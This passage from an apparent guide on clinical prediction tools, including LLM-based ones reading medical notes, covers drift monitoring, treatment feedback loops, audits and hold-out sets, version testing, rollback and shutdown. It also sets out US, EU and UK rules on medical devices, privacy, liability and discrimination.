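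In Bern, Noori and colleagues used a CUSUM chart to track the gap in the intensive care model's AUC between men and women. The chart crossed its warning limit once, reaching 0.231 against a limit of 0.225, and then fell back. They attributed the crossing to the small number of patients in each 18-day window. An investigation was still worthwhile, because the AUC over the whole period was lower for women (0.81) than for men (0.87).

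Monitoring several clinics together reduces false alarms but can hide a problem at one of them. Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* by adding artificial drift to the scores of an imaging model at four sites.

| What the monitor compared | Share of drift detected | Share of stable batches without an alarm |
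|---|---|---|
| All sites pooled with their pooled past scores | 55% | 93% |
| Each site with the pooled past scores | 90% | 65% |
| Each site with its own past scores | 86% | 86% |

Comparing each site's scores with its own past scores is clearly the best of the three methods, although one site had only 11 past scores, so the exact figures mean little. A clinic that has just joined has no past scores, which is another reason to begin there with a silent test.

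### How the tool distorts its own results

Once clinicians act on the scores, later records no longer show how accurate the model is. With a prognostic model, treatment can prevent the event that the model predicted. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 30% risk of hospital admission, and nurse visits halve that risk. Fifteen patients are admitted instead of 30, so the model seems to have overestimated the risk twofold. If the developer retrains it on these records, it will give similar patients a predicted risk of 15%. If the threshold for flagging patients for a visit is 20%, these patients will no longer be flagged or visited, and their risk will return to 30%.

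Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) give the example of QRISK3, a British model of heart risk, in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*. A high score may lead a doctor to prescribe statins, and a model retrained on the treated patients would underestimate the risk of similar patients. This error grows as the model and the treatment improve. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that the effects of such feedback may appear only after the model has been in use for some time, so a first year without visible problems does not rule them out.

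*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) concludes from a theoretical analysis that, in the settings it covers, a model that is well calibrated both before and after launch is not useful for treatment decisions. If the predictions had changed treatment and the treatment had worked, the observed risks would have moved away from the predicted ones. A fall in accuracy after launch does not by itself show that the model is doing harm.

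A diagnostic tool has a different problem, the partial verification already seen in the Stanford study. Doctors look for the condition mostly in flagged patients, so the records omit many of the cases the tool missed. In the invented clinic, where the true sensitivity is 85%, suppose doctors confirm all 425 correct flags and also notice 30 of the 75 missed cases. The records then contain 455 diagnoses, and the tool's apparent sensitivity is 93%. This figure rises if doctors rely more on the tool. If the absence of a flag reassures them, so that they notice only 16 of the 75 missed cases, the apparent sensitivity is 96%.

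The tool can also change its own inputs. In the Bern intensive care unit, doctors ordered a test for lactate, one of the model's inputs, within four hours after 74% of the model's alarms, compared with 60% after other moments in the same patients' stays. Noori and colleagues note that the doctors may have noticed the patients' decline independently of the alarms.

In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) simulated how treatment affects the monitoring of a model that predicts readmission to hospital. When clinicians arrange follow-up for high-risk patients, the observed PPV is too low and the observed NPV too high. A monitoring chart that ignored this effect was the fastest method to detect a decline when the model got worse for everyone, partly because the PPV had already dropped when clinicians started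 to use the model, but it was among the slowest in other situations. Methods that allowed for treatment did better, but without random assignment they assume that the records contain everything that influenced the clinician's choice, and records of a consultation rarely do.

### Audits and withheld flags

A clinic can find missed cases directly by assessing some unflagged patients. In the invented clinic, 75 of the 8,625 unflagged patients have the condition, so a random audit of 300 would find about three of them. The audit would take more than seven weeks of the clinic's assessment capacity and still leave the sensitivity very uncertain. Three cases in 300 are compatible with a true rate between 0.2% and 2.9%, which corresponds to between about 18 and 249 missed cases in the whole clinic and a sensitivity between 63% and 96%.

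Auditing mainly patients just below the threshold gives the developer more missed cases to learn from, but it does not make the estimate of the total number missed more precise. Suppose the 1,500 unflagged patients with the highest scores include 50 of the 75 missed cases. If the clinic takes 200 of its 300 audits from this group, it will find about seven missed cases instead of three. But most of the uncertainty about the total comes from the 7,125 patients with low scores, and the clinic now audits only 100 of them.

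The clinic can manage an audit of 25 patients a month and pool three years of results if the tool stays the same. It can audit more patients by testing everyone by telephone and fully assessing only those who do badly, though this will miss a few more cases. The clinic can also check which unflagged patients received a diagnosis later. This takes little work but is slow, and it depends on the same doctors who may have been reassured by the missing flag.

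Audits cannot show how accurate a prognostic model is for treated patients, because examining these patients cannot reveal what would have happened without treatment. Finding that out requires withholding flags from a random group of patients, often called a hold-out set, and following what happens to them under ordinary care. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) explains that flagged patients who went untreated are no substitute, because clinicians choose whom to leave untreated, usually for good reasons.

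| | Random audit of unflagged patients | Withheld flags |
|---|---|---|
| What it shows | How many cases the tool misses | What happens to flagged patients under ordinary care |
| Main use | Measuring the sensitivity of a diagnostic tool | Measuring benefit, and retraining a prognostic model |
| Who bears the cost | About 297 of 300 people have an assessment they did not need | Some people with the condition wait longer for a diagnosis |
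| Main weakness | Few cases found | Hard to justify once the tool has proven benefit |

If the hypothetical clinic withheld flags from a random 10% of its patients, about 42 people with the condition would miss a correct flag each year. Their doctors would find about 17 of them anyway, and the other 25 or so would wait longer for a diagnosis.

Chislett and colleagues describe the ethical conflict in withholding scores from some patients. A doctor who has a useful score ought to use it for her patient, but if every patient gets a score, the updated model becomes less accurate for everyone, including patients whose high risk it will then underestimate. The researchers compare three ways to choose who goes without a score. A random sample gives the best data and spreads the burden fairly, but usually without individual consent. Choosing whole clinics at random lets each doctor treat all patients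 alike, but care then depends on where a patient lives. Volunteers have consented, but they tend to differ from other patients, so the retrained model may work poorly for everyone else.

They conclude that hold-out sets are generally necessary for updating. This seems too strong for a tool that detects a condition already present, because random audits supply the missing diagnoses without withholding anyone's flag. The conclusion is more convincing for prognostic models with modest stakes, such as those that prompt a medication review. The limits on hiding flags in a trial, described in the previous section, also apply to hold-out sets.

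The numbers matter ethically too, because a group too small to answer the question puts patients at a disadvantage for nothing. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, derive a formula for detecting whether predictions change outcomes at all. If the outcome occurs in a share p of one group and q of the other, the number needed in each group is

N = 3.84 × [2(p + q) − (p + q)²] ÷ [2(p − q)²]

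For rates of 30% and 20%, this gives 144 patients in each group. With groups of that size, the expected difference only just reaches statistical significance, so the test would miss a real effect of that size about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 290 patients per group. Their own method goes beyond withholding flags and assigns the predictions at random. In a clinic, this would mean labelling healthy people as high-risk, which is rarely acceptable outside a simulation.

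### Choosing a response

The right response depends on the cause. Guan and colleagues compare correcting a model without finding the cause to treating a patient without a diagnosis. The table gives a plan for the invented clinic, and its numbers, like the launch limits, are examples.

| Trigger | Response | Who decides | What happens to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A template, scan or file format has changed the text | Fix the input | Software lead | The tool rescores everyone it scored on the faulty text |
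| Observed risks differ from predicted ones by more than a fifth over a year, but the ranking is still good | Recalibrate | Clinical lead, with a statistician | The old scores stay in use until the new ones pass a test |
| The wait for an assessment passes two weeks | Add staff or move the threshold | The group that set the threshold | Staff see flagged patients in order of risk |
| Audits show that the model ranks patients worse than before | Retrain or replace the model | Clinical lead and developer | The old version continues only if it still meets the launch limits |
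| Anyone proposes a new model, prompt or software version | Retest silently | Clinical lead | The old version keeps producing the flags |
| Answers to the fixed test notes change after an update | Roll back | Software lead, the same day | The old version rescores everyone since the update |
| A score reaches the wrong record, or a patient comes to serious harm, or no safe earlier version exists | Switch off | Clinical lead, nurse or manager, acting alone | Doctors look for the condition as they did before the tool |

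Fixing the input is the first step because it is often enough. Clalit could convert values from the new kit to the old scale instead of changing the model. If a template adds "Memory: no concerns" to every note, the software can delete the phrase before the model processes the note. Retraining the model on data from a broken scanner would build the fault into the next version.

Recalibration suits a model that still ranks patients well but whose probabilities have become too high or too low, which is a common problem. Guan and colleagues describe a study of seven kidney injury models over nine years in which the models continued to rank patients well but their predicted risks became less accurate. If prevalence in the invented clinic falls from 5% to 2.5% and nothing else changes, the odds of illness at every score fall by about half. A patient with a predicted risk of 10% now has a true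 risk of about 5%, and a true risk of 10%, the clinic's threshold, now corresponds to a predicted risk of almost 19%. The developer cannot estimate such a correction from treated patients, or from records in which nobody checked the patients the model did not flag.

Any change to the threshold should be based on the consequences of flagging or missing patients and on staff capacity, and should not be used to hide a fault. If a template problem has raised the share of patients flagged to 20%, raising the threshold will bring the number of flags back to normal, but the tool will also miss real cases.

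Retraining carries the most risk. The new model may lose accuracy on rare forms of the disease that the recent data hardly contain (catastrophic forgetting). The old tool also influenced the records, so the new model may wrongly learn from them that unflagged people are healthy. Some researchers favour models that update themselves continuously, since these can adapt to a change within days. Dolin and colleagues object that such models need a steady supply of confirmed diagnoses, can follow random noise, and make it impossible to tell which version scored a given patient. These objections are decisive for screening, where diagnoses arrive months later, so it is better to release new versions occasionally and test each one.

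### Testing a new version and going back

The silent test of a new version can be smaller than the one before launch, because the clinic can run the old and new versions on the same patients and concentrate on those the versions disagree about. Suppose both versions score 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the condition. The old version flags 138 and the new one 142, so a chart of flag numbers would show little change. But the new version has dropped 35 of the old flags and added 39 others. Clinicians assess these 74 people without knowing which version flagged them, and find the condition in 15 of the 35 and 6 of the 39. The new version finds nine fewer cases, so its sensitivity is about 67% instead of 85%.

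Patients flagged by both versions or by neither don't affect the difference in accuracy between the versions. They do affect each version's absolute accuracy, so the regular audits have to continue. Some of the 74 disagreements may reflect only the LLM's usual variation between runs. Fuller records can be kept for a few weeks after the switch, including the exact text the model received and its whole answer, as Noori and colleagues suggest for the period after an update.

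A clinic can roll back only if the old version is still available. A clinic that runs an open model on its own computers can keep the old files, prompt and settings together and restore them within an hour. If a supplier runs the model, it may retire the old version, so the clinic needs advance notice and enough time to complete a silent test of the replacement, as well as any approval the law requires. If the supplier replaces the model without notice and the clinic cannot roll back, the clinic should treat the new version as untested and switch it off.

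After restoring the old version, staff still need to correct the scores that the faulty version recorded. At 40 patients a day, a fault that lasts ten working days affects 400 people. Staff should use the log to identify these patients and rescore them with the old version. The nurse then calls the patients who should have been flagged, and reviews those who are no longer flagged before anyone cancels their appointments.

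### Switching the tool off

Any of the three people named in the plan should be able to stop the tool without a meeting, because an unnecessary stop interrupts screening for a few days, while a delay may harm someone. Before the tool is restarted, the clinical lead and the software lead should agree on what caused the problem, and the repaired tool should pass a silent test.

Doctors must know immediately when the tool is off, because they may otherwise take the absence of a flag as reassurance when nobody has screened the patient. The display should show "Not screened since 3 March" rather than a blank space. Staff continue to assess patients with open flags, unless the fault affects those flags, and the software keeps a list of everyone who would have been screened during the stop. If the stop lasts longer than a few weeks, the clinic can use a simple search for codes and drugs, or offer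 the telephone memory test to the patients whose age puts them at highest risk.

Staff can fall back on the usual ways of finding patients only if they have kept using them. A clinic that stopped asking older patients about their memory when it introduced the tool cannot expect its doctors to start asking again immediately. The clinic could practise by turning the tool off for one day each year and checking that all staff know what to do.

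A clinic should permanently withdraw a tool, even if nothing has broken, if the yearly review shows that doctors already knew about most of the flagged patients, that few of those diagnosed benefited from the diagnosis, or that a simple code search does almost as well. The clinic should then finish assessing the open flags, tell staff and patients that screening has ended, and keep the log, because a diagnosis that the tool missed may be discovered years later.

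## Legal status and responsibility

A missed diagnosis can be discovered years after a clinic stops using the tool, and someone may then be held responsible. Each party's duties to the patient depend on the country, the developer's stated purpose for the software, and who modified it afterwards.

### When US law treats the tool as a medical device

US law defines a medical device by its intended use, so software that a developer offers for detecting disease is a device unless an exemption applies. Many devices need the FDA's permission before sale. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted decision-support software that meets all four criteria in the table. These criteria are law. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them, but it is guidance and doesn't bind the agency or developers.

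| Criterion | A tool that reads notes and gives a clinician a risk score |
|---|---|
| The software does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from monitoring equipment | Usually met, because notes are text |
| It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines | Met if doctors generally accept that the information is relevant |
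| It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment | Not met, because the FDA treats a risk score for one condition as a specific output and not a recommendation |
| It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she need not rely primarily on the software | Depends on what the developer discloses and how urgent the decision is |

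The note "ECG shows atrial fibrillation" counts as medical information because a clinician has already interpreted the tracing, but hourly pulse and oxygen readings count as a pattern, even if the software takes them from the record. The sepsis tool tested in San Diego, which recalculates its score every hour from vital signs, would therefore probably fail the first criterion.

The FDA's definition of a medical image includes pictures taken for other reasons if software analyses them for a medical purpose. Taken literally, this covers a scanned or photographed letter that goes through text recognition. The agency probably did not have letters in mind, since its examples are medical scans, pathology slides and skin photographs, but a developer whose tool depends on scanned letters should ask the agency whether the definition applies.

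The feature "repeats questions" is easy to defend under the second criterion because any doctor would see why it matters. A classifier is harder to defend if it raises the score because a patient has many notes or because of how her doctor phrases things.

The third criterion covers only advice to health professionals, including registered nurses. NeuraHealth, the upload tool, would be a device simply because its developers intended it for patients as well as doctors.

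The fourth criterion is the hardest for a model that learned from data to meet. One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Although it was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, it fails because the developer does not explain which information the software takes from the record, give enough detail about the training and test data, or show which variables influenced the patient's result.

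This criterion applies to recommendations the software presents. A screening tool makes no recommendation about patients it does not flag, so the review that the exemption relies on does not cover missed cases.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, accepted lists of options but not single recommendations, and it named risk scores as outputs that fail the third criterion. The law firm Covington reports in *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) that critics objected to this because it forced developers to add artificial choices where clinical guidelines supported only one option.

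Software that gives a single output is still not exempt under the FDA's guidance of 6 January 2026. However, under a new policy of enforcement discretion, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The agency reissued the guidance on 29 January with a minor correction.

In a March 2026 webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras gave examples. Software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test qualifies for the policy. It does not qualify if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours, or if it adds genetic data whose relevance nobody has established. Software that estimates the risk of death within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant also qualifies, provided a professional reviews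 the estimates.

A probability of cognitive impairment would probably qualify by analogy. But none of the webinar's examples searches notes for undiagnosed patients, and the officials did not explain how to decide that only one output is appropriate. A doctor could reasonably follow up a flagged patient with a telephone test, blood tests or questions about depression. A developer could instead meet the third criterion outright by listing those options, but hiding the probability to do so would leave the clinician less informed.

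Enforcement discretion protects a developer less than the exemption does, because the software is still legally a device and the FDA can change its policy. The health department can also withdraw the exemption from a software function that is reasonably likely to cause serious harm, after giving notice and taking comments.

The FDA moved time pressure from the third criterion to the fourth, reasoning that a clinician in a hurry cannot review the basis of a result, so little changed for urgent uses. Alarms for sepsis or stroke still count as devices, as does software that predicts heart failure admissions from daily readings, which the FDA also considers time-critical. Vanderbilt's suicide score is hard to classify because it covers 30 days but clinicians are supposed to act on it during the visit.

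The FDA bases this reasoning on automation bias, which by its definition includes failing to act because no prompt appeared. In 2022 it also argued that a single answer makes automation bias more likely than a list does. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, however, radiologists shown a ranked list often repeated the first diagnosis when it was wrong, which gives reason to doubt that argument. The agency had good reason to drop its insistence on lists, but single answers are not safe either.

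To show the basis of a result, the FDA recommends that developers provide:

- the intended use, users and patients;
- the information the software needs, and of what quality;
- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the validation results;
- the facts about this patient that matter, including anything missing or unexpected.

The 2026 text adds that developers should put the most relevant information first and avoid overloading the reader. For a note-based tool, that could mean showing the quoted passage first, with a link to the validation results. The FDA expects the explanation even when the algorithm is proprietary, so a developer cannot withhold it on the grounds that another company supplies the LLM.

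In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it says is neither guidance nor a change of policy. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a proposal to grade risk by how independently the software acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Developers would run standard benchmarks and then confirm the results clinically, for example by silent testing. In October the FDA listed among its priorities for the next 12 months a draft guidance on generative AI and a final version of its 2025 draft on managing AI devices over their lifetime (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). It has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that uses generative AI, according to MedTech Dive.

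### The EU and the UK

The EU has no exemption like the American one. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least class IIa, so an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it before sale. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A memory tool might be class IIa, but a suicide-risk tool would probably be in a higher class. A hospital may build a device for its own patients without a notified body's assessment, but only if no equivalent product meets their needs and the hospital documents how it made and checked the device.

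The AI Act adds further duties, and it treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs a notified body. These duties were due to start in August 2027 for such devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

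| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, which include the triage of emergency patients | 2 December 2027 |

From then on, clinics must follow the developer's instructions, assign oversight to trained staff with the authority to act, monitor the tool and keep its logs for at least six months. Developers must design the tool so that those staff can remain aware of automation bias. Systems on the market before the deadline are generally exempt from the new duties until their design changes significantly.

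The EU may still reduce the overlap between the AI Act and device law. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the Omnibus lets the European Commission limit AI Act requirements where device law already covers the same matters. The Commission also proposed a separate reform of the device rules in December 2025, but it is not yet law.

The UK has no general AI law of this kind. Great Britain regulates medical software under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU rules, while Northern Ireland follows the current EU device rules. Under the British rules, much stand-alone software falls in class I, which manufacturers can certify themselves. The same memory tool could therefore need approval from an outside assessor, called a notified body, in Ireland but only its manufacturer's declaration in Great Britain. Since June 2025, manufacturers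 have also had to follow stricter rules on monitoring devices after sale.

NHS organisations must also meet clinical safety standards, which require a named clinician and a hazard log. The MHRA, which regulates medicines and devices, is still working on rules suited to generative AI. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that MHRA and FDA officials discussed the subject at a conference in Boston.

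### Changes after approval

Regulators approve a particular version of a device, but a clinic may need to recalibrate it within a year, and the LLM supplier may replace the model sooner.

| | When a change needs a new assessment | Changes agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| US, authorised devices | For most AI devices, when the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | The FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device |
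| EU device rules | When the change could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use | No general scheme |
| EU AI Act | When the change is a "substantial modification" | Changes that the developer described in the original assessment do not count |
| Great Britain | When the change to a device above class I is significant; makers of class I devices judge their own changes | Joint principles with the FDA and Canada's regulator, which are guidance |

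A change control plan has to state what will change, how the developer will test it and what result the changed model must reach. Such a plan can easily cover yearly recalibration to new patients, but not an unannounced new version of a supplier's LLM, because the developer cannot describe that change in advance. A developer that relies on an outside LLM therefore needs a contract that keeps the version from changing.

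If software falls outside FDA oversight, its developer can change the prompt at any time without telling the agency. The clinic's only protection is whatever it has written into its contract.

Clinics can also take on a manufacturer's duties unintentionally. Under EU law, these duties fall on anyone who changes a device's intended purpose or modifies it in a way that may affect compliance. Rewriting the prompt or using a dementia tool to look for depression would probably trigger them, but choosing a threshold within the range the developer allows should not.

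### Uploaded notes and privacy law

In the US, the privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) let a clinic use notes to treat patients. The clinic must sign a business associate agreement with any company that handles identifiable notes for it, which limits what the company may do with the notes. The web developer needs similar agreements with its LLM supplier and its cloud host, even if the host stores only encrypted files and has no key. A nurse who pastes an identifiable note into a public calculator that no such agreement covers has probably broken the rules, even if the page protects its traffic well.

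Even after signing the agreement, the supplier generally needs patients' authorisation to train its own products on their notes, unless the notes have been de-identified under a contract that allows this. HIPAA permits two methods of de-identification. One removes 18 kinds of identifier, including every date more precise than a year, and the other relies on an expert's finding that the risk of recognising anyone is very small. Both are difficult with free text, because a phrase such as "retired lighthouse keeper" may identify a patient even after software has deleted his name.

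Records from addiction treatment programmes have additional federal protection and often cannot be used or shared without the patient's consent. A hospital that copies the Wisconsin opioid screener should find out whether its own notes include such records.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the processing of health data, with listed exceptions. A clinic needs one of these exceptions and also a general legal ground for processing. For screening, the usual exception covers preventive medicine, diagnosis and care by staff bound to secrecy, and a public clinic's general ground is usually its public task. Consent is a poor choice because patients may not feel free to refuse and can withdraw it later. The clinic also needs a contract with each data processor and a safeguard for any transfer of data outside Europe. Because routine screening covers many patients, the clinic must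 also assess the risks to them in writing. The UK's version of the GDPR is very similar, and British clinicians also owe patients a common-law duty of confidence.

Training a model on the notes is a separate purpose that needs its own justification, such as research with safeguards. From March 2029, national bodies will also issue permits under the European Health Data Space for uses of health data that include training algorithms. Developers who want to test for bias may also need data on ethnicity, which the GDPR protects as strictly as health data. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus extends the legal basis for some of this processing.

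The GDPR also restricts significant decisions made by software alone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about credit scores that producing a score can be such a decision if others rely on it heavily. If a nurse reviews every flag, the clinic probably falls outside this rule. It is less clear whether the rule covers patients whom the software leaves unflagged with no human involved, but the clinic's legal position is stronger if those patients can still get an assessment in the ordinary way.

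Neither US nor EU law sets a single retention period for a screening log. US states set the periods for medical records, and the GDPR allows storage of personal data only for as long as the purpose requires. It is sensible for the clinic to keep its log as long as the patient's record, and for suppliers to delete their copies within days.

### Who answers for what

No US statute assigns responsibility for a screening tool, so most claims would fall under state negligence law. The patient would have to show that someone fell below a reasonable standard of care and that this caused harm. The table shows a sensible division of responsibility, which contracts and local law can change.

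| Problem | Developer | Clinic | LLM supplier | Clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool is less accurate than advertised | Answers for its claims and tests | Should have tested it locally | Answers for what it promised the developer | Can rely on the clinic's checks, within reason |
| An update changes the scores | Must test it and warn the clinic | Must watch for changes | Must give the notice in its contract | Reports odd results |
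| Nobody opens a flag | Only if a fault hid it | Must assign staff and chase open flags | No part | Answers if the flag was hers to open |
| A clinician declines a correct flag | Only if the display misled her | Must give her time and training | No part | Answers for an unreasonable decision |
| The tool misses a patient | Must disclose how often this happens | Must keep other ways of finding cases | Only for a fault in its model | Must still examine a patient who complains |
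| Notes leak | Answers for its systems | Answers for its choice of suppliers and its own staff | Answers for its systems | Answers for careless uploads |

When a hospital writes its own tool, as in Wisconsin and at Stanford, it takes on the first two columns together.

Ignored flags are the greater legal danger for a clinic, because the log is proof that the clinic was warned. Declining a flag is not negligent in itself, and a recorded reason such as "passage is about a relative" is a good defence. Accepting a flag and recording no follow-up looks much worse. In the Vanderbilt trial, many decisions to assess suicide risk were not followed by a documented assessment. If one of those patients had come to harm, the clinician would have had to explain the missing assessment. A clinic that launches a tool without enough staff to follow up its flags will routinely create such records.

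A tool that detects 85% of cases is expected to miss the other 15%, so a single missed case is weak evidence of fault. A legal claim is stronger if the developer advertised a higher detection rate, if the clinic's audits showed declining performance and nobody acted, or if a doctor sent a forgetful patient home because the tool had not flagged her. Many public calculators carry a warning against clinical use, and a clinic that screens with one anyway makes it easier for the developer to argue that the clinic is responsible.

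LLM suppliers are usually the hardest to hold liable, because their contracts tend to limit the damages they pay and the patient has no contract with them. American courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product, which matters because a patient can sometimes win a product liability claim without proving negligence.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but does not have to prove carelessness. A court can presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive exempts open-source software supplied outside any business, but still applies to a company that builds a commercial tool on it.

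Even people who want more monitoring disagree about who is responsible for it. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well but do not always do so, and that hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly. A contract can settle this by specifying who runs each check, who pays for it and how soon one party must tell the other about a problem.

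### Transparency, discrimination and accreditation

Since May 2025, a federal rule on discrimination in health care has required US providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their decision-support tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The rule applies whether or not the tool is a medical device. The developer of a structured model can list its inputs and leave these characteristics out, but an LLM that reads whole notes will receive them in phrases such as "82-year-old Black woman". A clinic should therefore assume that the rule covers the LLM and compare its results between groups.

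Since January 2025, a second rule has required companies that sell certified record systems to let users see a set of facts about each predictive tool they supply, including its training data, validation and known risks. In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping this requirement, so clinics should check whether it still applies. The rule never directly applied to makers of separate web applications. A clinic can make disclosure of the same facts a term of its contract, which would be enforceable whatever the department decides.

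Some states impose further requirements. Texas, for example, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients that they use it and to review the records it creates.

Accreditation guidance is voluntary so far. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance on governance, privacy, data security, incident reporting, bias and training. They also advised hospitals to check tools locally before use and to keep monitoring them. A hospital does not lose its accreditation for ignoring the guidance, but a patient's lawyer could cite it as evidence of what a careful hospital does.

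### The dispute over lighter regulation

Supporters of lighter rules argue that delay harms patients too. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, expects generative AI to improve diagnosis and bring care to underserved communities, and warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly calibrated rules could hold back useful tools and investment. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that some critics of the 2022 guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the FDA had added conditions that Congress never wrote. In Europe, Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that the Omnibus only postponed the problem.

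Opponents worry about untested tools in daily use. The FDA issued its January guidance without asking for public comment. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call this unusual for changes of this size. One lawyer told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Owens thinks monitoring standards are too loose.

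The case for speed is strongest for tools with proven benefit, which few note-based tools have. The dementia algorithm in Indianapolis did not increase diagnoses on its own, so delaying it by a year would have done patients little harm. Hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before outsiders had tested it. But approval before sale would not have been enough, because each hospital would still have needed to run its own test.

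The FDA is considering a compromise in which it would accept more uncertainty before a model is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz points out that the agency has offered this compromise before and has been reluctant to honor it. The compromise also depends on effective monitoring, and a single clinic has too few confirmed diagnoses to detect a moderate decline in performance quickly. Regulators could make it safer by requiring developers to pool results from many clinics and pay for some of the audits.
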